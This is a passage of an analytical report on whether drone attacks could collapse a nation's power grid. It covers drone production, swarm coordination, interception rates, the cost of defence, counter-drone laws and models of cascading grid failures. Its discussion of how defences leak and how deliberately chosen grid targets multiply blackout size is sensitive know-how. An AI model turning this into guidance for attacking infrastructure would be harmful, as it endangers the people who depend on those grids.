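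A state at war can spend more than any other kind of attacker. President Zelensky said in September 2026 that Russia planned to spend $12 billion the following year on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). The figure comes from Russian documents that Ukraine says its intelligence service obtained. At $70,000 each, $12 billion would buy about 170,000 drones, though jet-powered ones presumably cost more.

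Even states depend on others for parts. Bendett says Russia gets processors and other microelectronics with help from China, while Ukraine gets them with help from the United States and Europe. A supplier that cut off these parts could slow a build-up but would not reduce an existing stockpile.

Armed groups have used drones often, but on a much smaller scale. In HSToday's *From Autonomy to Swarms*, Kallenborn and the retired police officer John Sullivan write that Islamic State carried out hundreds of drone attacks in Iraq and Syria over several years. The Houthis in Yemen launched at least 18 attack drones and three missiles at American ships in one operation in January 2024. The May 2026 attack on Ukraine used more than 80 times as many drones. Iran also gives the Houthis help that a criminal gang would struggle to buy. Kallenborn and Sullivan think that even an operation like Spiderweb,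 with its 117 small drones, would be quite difficult for a group without a state's resources.

An individual can buy consumer drones and perhaps modify a few. Turchin repeats a suggestion that lone terrorists might one day buy thousands or even millions of killer drones on black markets, but someone would first have to manufacture that many and then lose control of them. According to Kallenborn and Sullivan, there have been only a few attempted armed drone attacks in the United States.

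If "enough" means thousands of long-range drones a month, the supply premise therefore almost certainly holds for Russia, and probably holds for China if it chose to build them. It is very unlikely to hold for an armed group without a state sponsor. Whether thousands a month are enough depends on how many get through and how quickly the victim repairs the damage.

### Ways of coordinating many machines

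The simplest arrangement is central control, in which one person or computer monitors the whole operation and tells every machine what to do. The machines can be cheap because the centre makes the decisions, but each needs a link to it. If the enemy jams the links or destroys the centre, coordination stops. A timetable is a special case of central control, in which planners give all the orders before launch and the machines need no links.

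An attacker can also arrange the machines in a hierarchy, as armies do. With one leader for every ten machines, a thousand machines need a hundred leaders, ten senior leaders above them and one commander at the top. The commander then exchanges messages with ten machines instead of a thousand. Losing a leader cuts off its group unless another machine can take over, so some ordinary members must carry the same computer and radio as the leader.

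Under shared decision-making, the machines divide up tasks without a commander. One common method works like an auction: each machine calculates how well placed it is for a task and announces the result, and the best placed takes the task. This copes well with losses, since the remaining machines can repeat the auction, but it requires much more communication. If a thousand machines all had to communicate directly with one another, they would form 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2, or 499,500, pairs. Designers avoid this by letting machines pass messages through their neighbours, but the messages then take longer to arrive, and two drones may act on different information.

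With local rules, as in Reynolds's simulated flocks, each machine reacts only to its nearest neighbours, and the group's behaviour emerges from these reactions. Each machine therefore needs hardly more computing power or radio traffic in a group of a thousand than in a group of ten. But even when a rule's effect on one machine is easy to see, its effect on a thousand is hard to predict, and it is harder still to find rules that make the group carry out a specific task.

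Real systems usually mix these methods. A person might choose the area, a leading drone might divide it into sections, and local rules might keep the drones from colliding. Whatever the mix, Bendett says, the drones in a working swarm must securely share each drone's condition and flight progress, and any change at the target.

### Swarms in experiments and in war

In the largest well-known experiment, in 2014, Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal at Harvard had 1,024 robots called Kilobots form shapes such as a star and the letter K on a flat surface. A Kilobot is about 3 centimetres wide, shuffles along on vibrating legs and can exchange infrared signals only with robots close to it. The researchers gave all the robots a picture of the shape and placed four of them by hand as a starting point. The rest crept around the edge of the group until each found a free place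 inside the outline. Nobody steered them, but people supplied the shape and the rules. Forming one shape took about 12 hours.

In 2016 American fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones in a test. Maas and colleagues write that the drones made decisions collectively, changed formation and showed "self-healing" behaviour, meaning the group reorganised itself when a drone dropped out. Doing this in the air and in real time is much harder than doing it on a table, but no enemy was trying to stop the drones, and people chose their tasks.

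Israel's disputed drone swarm over Gaza in May 2021 put the idea to use in combat. According to Maas and colleagues, the drones searched, identified targets and in some cases struck them. Much less is known than in the Harvard experiment about what the drones decided among themselves, because an army has little reason to publish such details.

Ukraine's use of Swarmer's software is the best-documented case from 2025. The Cipher Brief, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Ukrainian units had used the system more than 100 times, with three to eight drones at a time. After an operator approved an attack, the drones chose the route and timing themselves. The report does not include how often the attacks succeeded.

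The number of cooperating machines fell as conditions became more like war, from 1,024 on a table to 103 in an unopposed flight and at most eight at the Ukrainian front. Mike Studeman, a former commander of US naval intelligence, told The Cipher Brief that true swarms in complicated combat are "probably a bridge too far today". But DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, says the United States could deploy swarms of up to 1,000 armed drones by 2027.

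The evidence from 2026 does not show a jump to such numbers. An operator must still approve each strike by Fink and Westlake's drones. Some of Russia's jet-powered Gerans now have what UNN calls online control, which lets someone on the ground direct them during flight. This makes a long-range drone more flexible, but the control is central, and the drones need not exchange any information with one another.

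### Whether fixed targets need a swarm

Turchin thinks that the main power of drones is their ability to act in swarms. This may be true on a battlefield, where targets move and hide, but it is less obvious for infrastructure, because a power station doesn't move. Russia's attacks rely on targets staying in place. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso note in *Highlights of Institute Assessment of Alabuga Drone Documents* that crews program the Geran-2's target and route before launch. Joey Gagnard, a former US Army chief warrant officer, told The Cipher Brief that a terrorist who had studied a poorly defended site in advance "wouldn't need very smart drones".

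An attacker can also use numbers in place of coordination. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* reports that Russia has often lost more than 75 per cent of its drones and kept attacking, and argues that the cumulative effect matters more than whether any single drone hits its target. Kallenborn and Sullivan point out that swarming would make each drone more expensive and the operation more difficult.

Sending more drones is a wasteful substitute for coordination. Suppose each drone has a one-in-ten chance of scoring a hit, which is Withington's rule of thumb, and each of 100 targets needs only one hit. If the attacker assigns 22 drones to each target before launch, each target has a 1 − 0.9²², or about 90 per cent, chance of being hit at least once. So 2,200 drones hit about 90 targets, and many of them go to targets that others have already hit. If the drones could share their results and each went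 to a target that was still intact, about 900 would hit the same number.

In this example, perfect cooperation reduces the number of drones needed by about 60 per cent, but a real swarm would save less. A drone that destroys itself on impact cannot report the result, so another has to observe and relay it. A drone that changes target late may not have enough fuel to reach the new one. If a large machine needs several hits, some of the extra drones in the timetable are useful.

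Drones that shared their positions could also adjust their speed to arrive together. Wind, small differences between engines and small navigation errors add up over a long flight, and a timetable cannot correct for them. This is probably why Russia's drones fail to arrive together. Better timing would matter most to an attacker who needed several failures at once, and much less to one who planned to return every night for months.

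Supporters of swarms also argue that drones that can decide for themselves may carry on when jamming cuts them off from their operator. This is an advantage over drones that a person steers, but not over an attack run on a preset timetable, which needs no radio link. A defender can also jam the links within a swarm. Kallenborn adds in *Swarming Drones* that swarms need a strong industrial base to sustain them.

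The attackers who would gain most from a swarm are the least able to build one. An armed group with 20 drones can't waste half of them, but it lacks the engineers and factories to build a swarm. A state that makes 6,000 strike drones a month can make up for poor coordination by building more. A campaign against fixed targets requires little coordination beyond competent planning, which a state able to build enough drones can almost certainly manage. A single, sudden attack on a whole country would depend much more on timing the strikes and reassigning drones during the attack, and no one has yet shown these working on that scale in war.

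### Faults that affect the whole fleet

Mass production and swarming both encourage an attacker to use identical machines, which can all fail for the same reason. Suppose that each of 1,000 drones has a 10 per cent chance of failing because of its own defect, such as a loose wire. About 100 will fail, and the attacker can count on roughly 900. Suppose instead that their shared software has a 10 per cent chance of containing an error that disables them all. The average loss is still 100, but either none of the drones fail or all of them do. Sending more drones doesn't help, because the extra ones contain the same error.

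The error could come from a mistake in a stored map, a situation the programmers never tested, or a tampered update. In a swarm, it can also spread through the messages the drones send each other. If one drone wrongly reports that the group has destroyed a target, the others may leave it alone, even though their own software is working correctly.

According to NV, entire production batches of Russia's Kh-101 cruise missiles had to go back to the factory because a manufacturing fault prevented some from separating cleanly from the bombers that carried them. Fixing a mechanical fault like this takes time and workers, but programmers can sometimes correct software between one night's attack and the next. A shared error is therefore a bigger danger to an attacker who is counting on one decisive strike than to one who can try again.

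An attacker can reduce the risk of one fault stopping every drone by buying different models. The Pentagon's second competition tested 23 models from 19 companies, and Ukraine's roughly 160 makers of FPV drones are unlikely to all make the same mistake. But drones from different makers can cooperate only if they use the same message format and interpret it in the same way. A fault in the software they share to do this could still stop all of them at once.

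## Reaching the targets: range, interception and the cost of defence

A state at war can build thousands of long-range drones a month, and some reach their targets in almost every large attack. The dispute is over how many get through, and whether a country at peace would stop as large a share as Ukraine does.

### Range, load and price

An aircraft's take-off weight is the combined weight of its structure, fuel or batteries, and load. Imagine a drone that weighs 200 kilograms at take-off, half of it frame and engine. With 20 kilograms of fuel, it can carry 80 kilograms of explosive. Doubling its range takes roughly twice the fuel, which leaves only 60 kilograms for explosive. Extending the range without reducing the load requires a bigger aircraft with a stronger engine, which costs more and is easier to spot.

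Small electric drones have a shorter range because a battery stores far less energy per kilogram than petrol. This is the main reason the drones in the Pentagon's tests flew only 10 or 15 kilometres, while Russia's Geran-5 flies about 950.

Faster weapons also cost more. At 200 kilometres an hour, a flight of 950 kilometres takes nearly five hours, which gives the defenders plenty of time to respond. Fakti.bg reports that Ukraine's military intelligence puts the range of Russia's new Filin cruise missile at up to 1,200 kilometres and its top speed at 800 kilometres an hour. The missile could cover 950 kilometres in an hour and a half, but its warhead weighs only 50 or 100 kilograms.

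An attacker who wants to reach targets all over a large country therefore has to buy long-range machines or launch short-range ones from inside it. A drone that costs less than $50,000 cannot cross an ocean, so an attacker would have to launch it much closer to the United States. The investor Todd Stein misses this trade-off between price and range in a commentary for Fortune, *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure* (2026), when he warns that geography may not protect the United States from drones, which "often cost less than $50,000".

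### Operation Spiderweb

The best-known drone attack launched from inside the target country is Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025. The Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025* describes 117 small drones attacking four Russian airfields at once, after more than a year and a half of preparation. Janes lists a fifth airfield, where the attack failed because the munitions exploded on the way.

Accounts of the damage differ, even on the Ukrainian side. The Security Service claims that the drones destroyed 41 aircraft and did more than $7 billion of damage. Ukrainian officials quoted by Stars and Stripes (2025) said that the drones hit 41 aircraft but destroyed only 12. American officials cited in Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) estimated that the drones hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. Russia's deputy foreign minister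 denied that the attack had destroyed any, and Reuters quotes him promising that Russia would restore the damaged ones. The American estimate is probably the most reliable, since Washington had less reason than Ukraine or Russia to distort the numbers. By that estimate, the attack destroyed about one aircraft for every 12 drones.

Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) presents the operation as a blueprint that should shape how states defend themselves. The operation shows that distance from the border does not protect targets and that a hundred cheap drones can seriously damage a few valuable ones, but it is weak evidence about an attack on a whole infrastructure system.

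The German energy company E.ON alone runs about 2,720 substations, the sites where electricity changes voltage or passes from one line to another. If 117 drones each disabled a different substation, they would knock out only about 4 per cent of the company's total. Whether that could be enough to cause a collapse depends on how failures spread.

The targets were also unusually fragile and hard to replace. A parked bomber has a thin metal skin, and a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) claims that Russia no longer has the technology to build more. Factories still make power equipment, although replacing it can be very slow.

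Spiderweb also took long preparation, from which CEPA, an American think tank, infers that Ukraine combined satellite images, intercepted signals and people on the ground. A larger operation would need even more of this work, and the attacker could not count on the same surprise the following night. Spiderweb is therefore better evidence for what a single strike can achieve than for whether a campaign could do damage faster than crews can repair it.

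### Layers of defence

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) divides air defence into active measures, which stop the attacking aircraft, and passive measures, which limit what it can achieve. Active defence begins with detection. Radar, cameras, microphones and radio receivers each pick up different signs of a drone, and a person or software must decide whether a signal comes from a drone, a bird or an airliner.

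Jamming drowns out the radio signals a drone uses for steering or navigation, so the drone gets lost or falls. Guns are cheap to fire but protect only a small area. Interceptor drones chase the attacker and ram it or explode beside it. Missiles have the longest range and can stop fast targets, but they are expensive and scarce. Physical protection is passive and consists of nets, concrete walls and bunkers, spare equipment, and spreading equipment over many sites.

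Layers of defence can stop most drones even when no single layer is very good, because their effects multiply. If each of three layers stops half of the drones that reach it, only 12.5 per cent get through all three (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

But this calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, and they often share sensors. If the sensors detect only nine drones in ten, the tenth gets past every gun and interceptor. The leakage is then 10 per cent plus 12.5 per cent of the remaining 90, or about 21 per cent. Adding more guns could not bring it below 10 per cent. Both exercises run by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law found detection to be the main weakness.

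### How many get through

If an attacker sends N machines and the defence stops a share p of them, then

machines through = N(1 − p)

On the night of 3–4 November 2026, Russia launched 310 drones at Ukraine. The Ukrainian Air Force said it shot down or jammed 272 of them, according to Fakti.bg. By that count, the share intercepted, p, was about 0.88, and 38 drones got through.

The count comes from the defender, and outsiders can't easily check it. An air force may be tempted to overstate its success, or may count one wreck twice by mistake. Some of the 38 may have crashed or been decoys, so not all of them necessarily hit anything. Withington's rule of thumb, that about 10 per cent get through and hit, is close to this figure, but it probably comes from similar reports.

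Small changes in a high interception rate can make a large difference to the damage an attack does. If Ukraine had stopped 94 per cent instead of 88, the number getting through would have halved to about 19. At 76 per cent, it would have doubled to about 74.

The interception rate, p, falls when an attack exceeds what the defence can handle, because crews can track and engage only so many targets at once, guns need reloading, and missile stocks run down. Suppose a defence can engage 500 drones in a night and stops 88 per cent of those it engages. If the attacker sends 500, 60 get through. If the attacker sends 1,000, 560 get through, made up of 60 that were engaged and 500 that were not. Doubling the size of the attack therefore lets through more than nine times as many drones and lowers p from 0.88 to 0.44.

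Real defences probably weaken more gradually than in this example, and Ukraine's have survived attacks several times larger than the one in November. Still, the example shows why the interception rate on an ordinary night doesn't reliably predict the rate on an exceptional one. A shortage of missiles could also lower p over a long campaign, even if no single attack were very large.

The rate also changes as each side learns. According to a French senators' report quoted by Theatrum Belli, each side in Ukraine takes an average of six weeks to respond to the other's new drone technology. A figure for p therefore describes conditions at a particular time rather than a fixed property of the weapon.

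### Cost exchange

Cost exchange compares what an attacker spends on a weapon with what the defender spends on stopping it. If a $1 million missile shoots down a $70,000 Geran drone, the defender has spent about 14 times as much as the attacker, and commentators often conclude from this that the defender is losing.

This comparison leaves out what the drone would have destroyed. Let c be the price of the interceptor, k the chance that it stops the drone, h the chance that the drone would otherwise hit its target, and V the loss if it did. Firing is worthwhile when

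k × h × V > c

With k at 0.8, h at one in three and V at $6 million, the missile prevents an expected loss of $1.6 million, so a $1 million missile is worth firing whatever the drone cost. V should also include the harm to everyone who loses electricity, which may be far greater than the price of the equipment. If the drone threatens only an empty field, V is close to zero and the missile is not worth firing.

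The price ratio still matters because it affects how long each side can keep going. Russia's 6,000 strike drones a month would cost about $420 million at $70,000 each. Firing one $1 million missile at each of them would cost $6 billion. Even if every shot were worth its price, the defender could run out of money or, more likely, missiles. Cheap interceptors therefore matter a great deal. If an interceptor drone cost $5,000 and it took two to bring down one Geran, the defender would spend a seventh as much as the attacker.

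Cost ratios can also overstate the attacker's advantage. The Philadelphia Inquirer column compares drones costing around $2,000 each with the claimed $7 billion of damage in Spiderweb. The 117 drones would have cost $234,000, so the ratio is about 30,000 to one. But this leaves out a year and a half of work by an intelligence service, which probably cost far more than the drones, and it assumes Ukraine's damage claim is accurate.

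Stein argues that companies should include the risk of attack in the cost of owning a facility. A single huge refinery may be cheaper to run than several small ones, but an attacker gains more from hitting it. He has a point, but he doesn't estimate how likely an attack is, and without that estimate a company cannot tell how much efficiency to give up.

### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), published a month after the film's release, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, accepted that the technology existed but thought the story built on it was science fiction. Mind Matters (2018) reproduces his list of the film's assumptions: that governments will mass-produce tiny killer drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence against them exists, that governments cannot keep military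 weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. He called them "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

In a 2018 reply quoted in the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), Russell and colleagues repeated his point that a few people could launch any number of such weapons, and called this an inescapable consequence of autonomy. They also disputed that such weapons were far off. The Switchblade, a small American drone designed to kill people, was already in mass production.

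Russell has proved closer to right about production. Governments now buy small armed drones by the million, which few people expected in 2017. But they buy them mainly for use at the front, and a pilot steers nearly every one, so they are not the weapons of mass destruction shown in the film.

Scharre was right that defences would appear, and he can point to the 272 of 310 drones that Ukraine reportedly stopped (p = 0.88). Those were large, long-range drones, however, so the rate does not show how well a city could protect its inhabitants from thousands of tiny ones. A defence can also be effective without stopping every drone, and Russell can point to the 38 that Ukraine did not stop.

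Terrorists have obtained armed drones. Scharre expected this because he thought they already had access to the basic technology. In 2024 the FBI stopped a man in Tennessee who, according to Stein, planned to attack an electrical substation with a drone carrying explosives. But no terrorist group has mounted a coordinated attack close to the scale shown in the film. A state's security service carried out the closest equivalent, Spiderweb.

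Russell's argument about scale is sound, but it addresses only the need for a pilot for every drone. A small group would still have to make or buy the drones, store them, bring them within range and get them past the defences. The argument would be much stronger if those tasks also no longer required many people.

### Whether drones favour the attacker

Calcara and colleagues tested the broader claim that drones had revolutionised war by making attack easier, putting weak states on a level with strong ones and ending close combat. They found no support for any of these effects in the wars in Libya (2019–2020), Syria (2011–2021) and Nagorno-Karabakh (2020).

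They explain this by a competition between hiding and finding. Since the 1960s, sensors and guided missiles have made it likely that each side can destroy whatever it can see in the air. Air forces and air-defence crews must therefore both avoid being seen while they look for targets. Drones are subject to the same competition. They did well where the defence was weak or badly run, and they needed support from other weapons and trained people.

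Azerbaijan's drones destroyed many Armenian vehicles in Nagorno-Karabakh, but Armenia had no layered air defence and moved troops in the open by day. Azerbaijan also had help from Turkey, including skilled personnel and electronic warfare units. These conditions weaken what looks like the best case for a drone revolution in warfare. If drones were a cheap way for a weaker side to match a stronger one, Armenia should have turned to them, but it turned to ballistic missiles as a last resort.

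Calcara and colleagues concede that their evidence is not definitive. They studied drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms and fly home after a mission, which are too valuable to lose in large numbers. A Geran makes only one flight, so its vulnerability matters less. Their finding that air defences can shoot drones down has held up well, but it does not imply that a drone bombardment will fail.

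The more relevant finding here is that drones did not make weaker forces a match for stronger ones. *Drones Are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine but in an Evolutionary Fashion*, a later CNAS analysis (2024), likewise concluded that drones had not fundamentally changed the war. Both works are about winning battles, whereas an attacker trying to wear down a power grid needs only a steady number of hits. Even a sceptic about the drone revolution could therefore accept the premise that a state with Russia's resources can get enough drones past the defences.

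### Countries at peace

Ukraine achieved its interception rate through years of practice. Elsewhere, most power stations have no means of stopping a drone, and their operators are often not legally allowed to try.

US law treats a drone as an aircraft, so interfering with one was long illegal for almost everyone. At the time of the Grand Forks exercise in October 2025, only four federal departments could take action against drones, and only to protect certain sites, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. President Trump signed the SAFER SKIES Act later that year as part of the annual defence law. The Act now lets local, state and federal police track threatening drones by their radio signals and take control of them, according to Facilities Dive.

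Utilities gained no such power. A bill in the House of Representatives, the *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026), would give it to trained and certified staff at sites that the government classes as high-risk. It would also offer $250 million in grants for equipment and protect the staff from lawsuits except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The power would expire in September 2031. According to CBS News, utilities generally want wider powers, but civil liberties groups and some people in aviation object that badly regulated countermeasures could threaten privacy. A company that jams or shoots at the wrong aircraft could also do more harm than the drone it was trying to stop.

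France has gone further with a broad defence law, *LOI no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026). According to an October 2026 Reuters report, the law lets approved operators of critical infrastructure and their contractors detect, jam and shoot down drones near designated sites. The government wants those sites equipped by 2027, and its testing programme had by then catalogued 17 counter-drone systems. Socialist deputies in the Assemblée nationale had proposed that operators act only in coordination with the state's local representative, because they regarded defence against drones as the state's job.

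That disagreement exists across Europe. Austria announced plans in September 2026 to give operators similar powers, because the state could not guard every site. Poland already authorises designated security units to destroy drones in restricted zones around energy facilities. Germany still leaves the task to the police, though its interior ministry is reviewing the rules. The head of Finland's grid operator told Reuters the job should stay with the authorities and the armed forces.

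Two people at energy companies on NATO's eastern flank said that even with legal permission, operators might hesitate to bring down a drone until somebody settled who pays if it falls on a house or a person. The German arms company Rheinmetall, which sells counter-drone systems, says the delay between detecting a drone and deciding what to do is often the biggest obstacle.

Most drone incidents so far have been minor. Sightings have closed European airports, and the authorities at the Paris Olympics reported an average of six unauthorised flights a day. In the United States, drones have crashed into the stands at a tennis tournament and a baseball game without hurting anyone. In December 2025, drones flew over the French navy's nuclear submarine base near Brest.

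A more serious incident occurred in August 2026, when a drone carrying explosives was found near a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig/Halle airport. Germany blamed Russia, which denied it. Whoever was responsible had brought an armed drone close to a valuable target in a country at peace. But the incident involved only one drone, and the collapse claim requires hundreds or thousands.

An attacker could need several times as many drones against a prepared defender as against one taken by surprise. Under the leakage formula, if a country stopped only 20 per cent of 117 drones, about 94 would get through. At the interception rate Ukraine reported for the November night, only about 14 would, and an attacker would need to send roughly 770 drones to get 94 through.

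The attacker's advantage would shrink once the country began to defend itself, though probably more slowly than in Ukraine's six-week cycle, because a country at peace must first buy equipment and train crews. An attacker hoping for national collapse would have to do most of the damage before defences improved, or keep enough drones in reserve to continue afterwards. The penetration premise is therefore easiest to meet in a short surprise attack, but persistence is more likely to require a long campaign.

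Leonhard Birnbaum, chief executive of E.ON, said in September 2026 that operators must assume some attacks will succeed. European utilities have long prepared to restore service rather than prevent attacks, and the Baltic states and Poland are now adding bunkers, nets and stocks of hard-to-replace equipment. The French law also lets the government order vital operators to hold enough essential parts and materials to last up to six months without normal supplies.

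## How a failure spreads through a power grid

Even a good air defence lets some drones through, and the harm they do depends partly on how the power grid responds to losing the equipment they hit.

### Keeping a grid in balance

Power stations generate electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it across the country, and local distribution lines deliver it to customers. Grids store very little electricity, so generation must match consumption second by second. In Europe, the generators in conventional power stations turn in step, and the current alternates 50 times a second (50 hertz). Operators can tell from this frequency whether generation matches consumption. If a large power station stops, the remaining generators have to deliver more power than their turbines supply, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Other power stations then raise their output. If the frequency still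 falls too far, automatic load shedding disconnects groups of customers until supply and demand match again.

Frequency is almost the same all over a connected grid, but voltage varies from place to place. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains as energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Motors and heavily loaded lines lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, while lightly loaded lines raise it by producing reactive power. Reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so operators need equipment to control it in every part of the grid.

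A protective relay measures the current, voltage or frequency at one point and opens a switch if the reading passes a set limit. Engineers then say that the line or power station has "tripped". Tripping protects the equipment from damage, so it can usually go back into service later. But a relay responds only to conditions at its own location, and disconnecting one line can push others past their limits.

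To stop faults from spreading, operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to keep working after the loss of any single component. They calculate what the flows and voltages would be without each component in turn, and change how they run the grid if any result is unsafe. After a real loss, they adjust the grid again so that it can survive another. The rule suits accidents, which usually happen one at a time, but an attack with hundreds of drones could break several components at once.

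### A cascade in four lines

A hypothetical city uses 240 units of power and receives all of it through four identical lines, each able to carry 100. When all four lines are working, each carries 60.

| Lines lost | Load | Load on each remaining line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 60 | Normal supply |
| One | 240 | 80 | Normal supply |
| Two | 240 | 120 | Both remaining lines trip and the city goes dark |
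| Two, with 40 units of load shed | 200 | 100 | Five-sixths of the load stays on |

In a simple example, four lines supply a city, and any two of them can carry at most five-sixths of its load. Losing one line does no harm. If two fail, the other two overload and switch off, even though they are undamaged, and the whole city loses power. Cutting off a sixth of the load before that happens keeps the power on for everyone else.

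If there are n lines, each with capacity C, and k of them fail, the others can carry the load L as long as

L ≤ (n − k) × C

The city satisfies the N-1 rule because the limit is still 300 units after one line is lost. Losing a second line lowers the limit to 200. If the city had been using 190 units, the same damage would not have cut off any customers. The effect of an attack therefore depends on both what the attacker destroys and how heavily loaded the grid is at the time.

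The outcome also depends on timing. If the two lines fail an hour apart, the operator has an hour to prepare for the second failure, perhaps by starting a power station inside the city or cutting some of the load. If they fail within seconds of each other, only automatic load shedding is fast enough. The drones in Russia's large attacks tend not to arrive together, which probably helps Ukraine's grid operators as well as its air defences.

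Real grids are more complicated because electricity follows every available path at once. A path that opposes the current twice as much as another carries half as much power, so 90 units would split into 60 and 30. Operators have only limited means of moving power to a line with spare capacity. When a line trips, its power may shift to a distant line, which heats up, sags and may touch a tree. Sagging lines contributed to the North American blackout of August 2003.

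As more lines trip, the grid can split into islands. If an island has too little generation, its frequency falls and it has to shed load. If it can't shed load fast enough, its power stations disconnect to avoid damage and the island loses power. An island with too much generation has to shut some of it down. The cascade stops when no remaining equipment is beyond its limits, which may be after two failures or after everything has tripped.

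### Networks without electricity

Researchers have studied cascades with two kinds of model. Topological models represent the grid as a network of points and links and leave out the physics of electricity. In the four-line example, such a model might count the city as safe after two lines fail, because the other two still connect it to the power stations. Some topological models add a simple rule for spreading the load, such as passing it from a failed point to its nearest neighbours.

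Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues published the best-known topological model of interdependent networks in *Nature* in 2010. Their 2009 preprint, *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, describes two networks, such as a power grid and the communication network that controls it, in which each point needs a partner in the other. When a power station fails, its partner server fails too. This may cut other servers off from the rest of their network, and the power stations that depend on them then fail. The process repeats until no more points fail.

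Two networks that depend on each other are surprisingly fragile. On its own, a random network in which each point has four links on average keeps one large connected part until about 75 per cent of its points have failed at random. If two such networks depend on each other completely, both fall apart once about 39 per cent of the points in one of them have failed. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field, emphasises that the breakdown is also abrupt. A single network shrinks gradually as points fail, but two coupled networks can go from mostly working to broken with very little extra damage. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a few very well-connected points make a single network more robust against random failures but make coupled networks more fragile.

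These findings depend mainly on the model's rule that a power station stops the moment it loses its server. Real power stations can often keep running without a data link, at least for a while, and communication sites often have batteries. The model therefore shows the danger of a badly designed system, but it does not show that existing grids are that badly designed.

### Models that follow the power

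Power-flow models calculate how electricity redistributes itself after each failure. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) tested whether topological and power-flow models agree. They used data from 40 areas of the grid that serves the eastern United States and Canada, each with 336 to 1,473 points, and a standard test network of 300 points. They removed up to ten points from each network, at random or by one of several deliberate rules.

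They then measured the harm in three ways. Two were topological: the average distance between points, and the share of power stations that each point could no longer reach. The third was the size of the blackout in a power-flow simulation, measured as the total load cut off by the end. After each failure, the program recalculated the flows, found the next line that would trip from overload, removed it and repeated the calculation. If the grid split, the program adjusted or shut down generators in each island and cut off customers where supply was still short.

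Averaged over many runs, the three measures showed similar trends, and deliberate removals did more harm than random failures on all of them. Losing ten random points blacked out 20 per cent of the load on average, while losing ten chosen by the most harmful deliberate rule blacked out 72 per cent. Ten points were at most about 3 per cent of any network, so damage to a small part of a grid can black out a large share of its load.

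The measures often gave conflicting results for individual runs. Across all runs, the correlation between the loss of connections and the size of the blackout was 0.48, so one accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other. Many disturbances that cut less than 10 per cent of the connections still caused very large blackouts. The measures also gave different answers about which rule for deliberately choosing targets did the most harm. Hines and colleagues conclude that purely topological measures can be misleading on their own and might lead utilities to protect the wrong things.

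Their own model was also greatly simplified. It used a linear approximation that leaves out voltage and reactive power, so it could not have reproduced the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. They also balanced supply and demand within each area before the runs, so they tested each area in isolation. A real area might get help from its neighbours or cause them to fail too. The 72 per cent figure therefore should not be read as a forecast for a whole country.

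Topological models can understate the danger. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) compared a simple topological model of contagion with a power-flow model and found the grid much more vulnerable in the power-flow model. In the contagion model, a failure spreads only between neighbours, while in the power-flow model it can cause an overload at the other end of the grid.

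They then studied a grid coupled to a communication network and reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Buldyrev and colleagues. In most of their physics-based models, stronger coupling made the grid safer because operators and control systems could detect and respond to trouble. It made the grid less safe only in the extreme case where every communication failure immediately caused a grid failure. Whether interdependence is dangerous therefore depends on how equipment behaves when it loses its link. For example, a substation that keeps following its last instructions benefits from communication but doesn't fail as soon as the link is lost.

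Links between power grids also have mixed effects. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) uses a mathematical model in which a few links make a grid's largest cascades less common, because the grid can pass excess load to its neighbours. With too many links, the grid takes on more excess load from its neighbours than it passes to them. An intermediate number of links minimises a grid's own risk, but adding links makes the largest cascades in the whole system larger.

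### Why very large blackouts happen so often

Large blackouts are much more common than they would be if blackout sizes followed a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes people's heights. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and colleagues, 2007) reviewed records from several countries and found that the frequency of large blackouts falls with size roughly as a power law. Under one simple power law, for instance, a blackout ten times as large is one-tenth as likely. Under a normal distribution, most blackouts would be close to the average size, and one ten standard deviations above it would not be expected in the lifetime of the universe.

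A bell curve results from adding up many small, independent effects. In a cascade, the effects are not independent, because each failure makes the next more likely. Suppose that each failure causes λ further failures on average, with λ below 1. One initial failure then leads to an expected total, including itself, of

1 / (1 − λ)

Let λ be the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If λ is 0.5, one initial failure leads to an expected total of 2 failures, including the first. If λ is 0.9, the total is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. A small increase in the strain on the grid can therefore multiply the expected size of the cascade.

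Dobson and colleagues suggest that grids tend to drift towards this dangerous region. Spare capacity shrinks as demand grows and companies try to get more use out of existing equipment. After a large blackout, engineers strengthen the weak parts, and spare capacity grows again until demand catches up. They also warn that some ways of preventing small blackouts could eventually make large ones more likely. If they are right, an attacker would not have to make a grid fragile, because the normal pressures of running it may bring it close to that state. But nobody outside the control room can easily know how close a grid is on a given day, so the attacker could not count on a large cascade.

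### The paper that reached Congress

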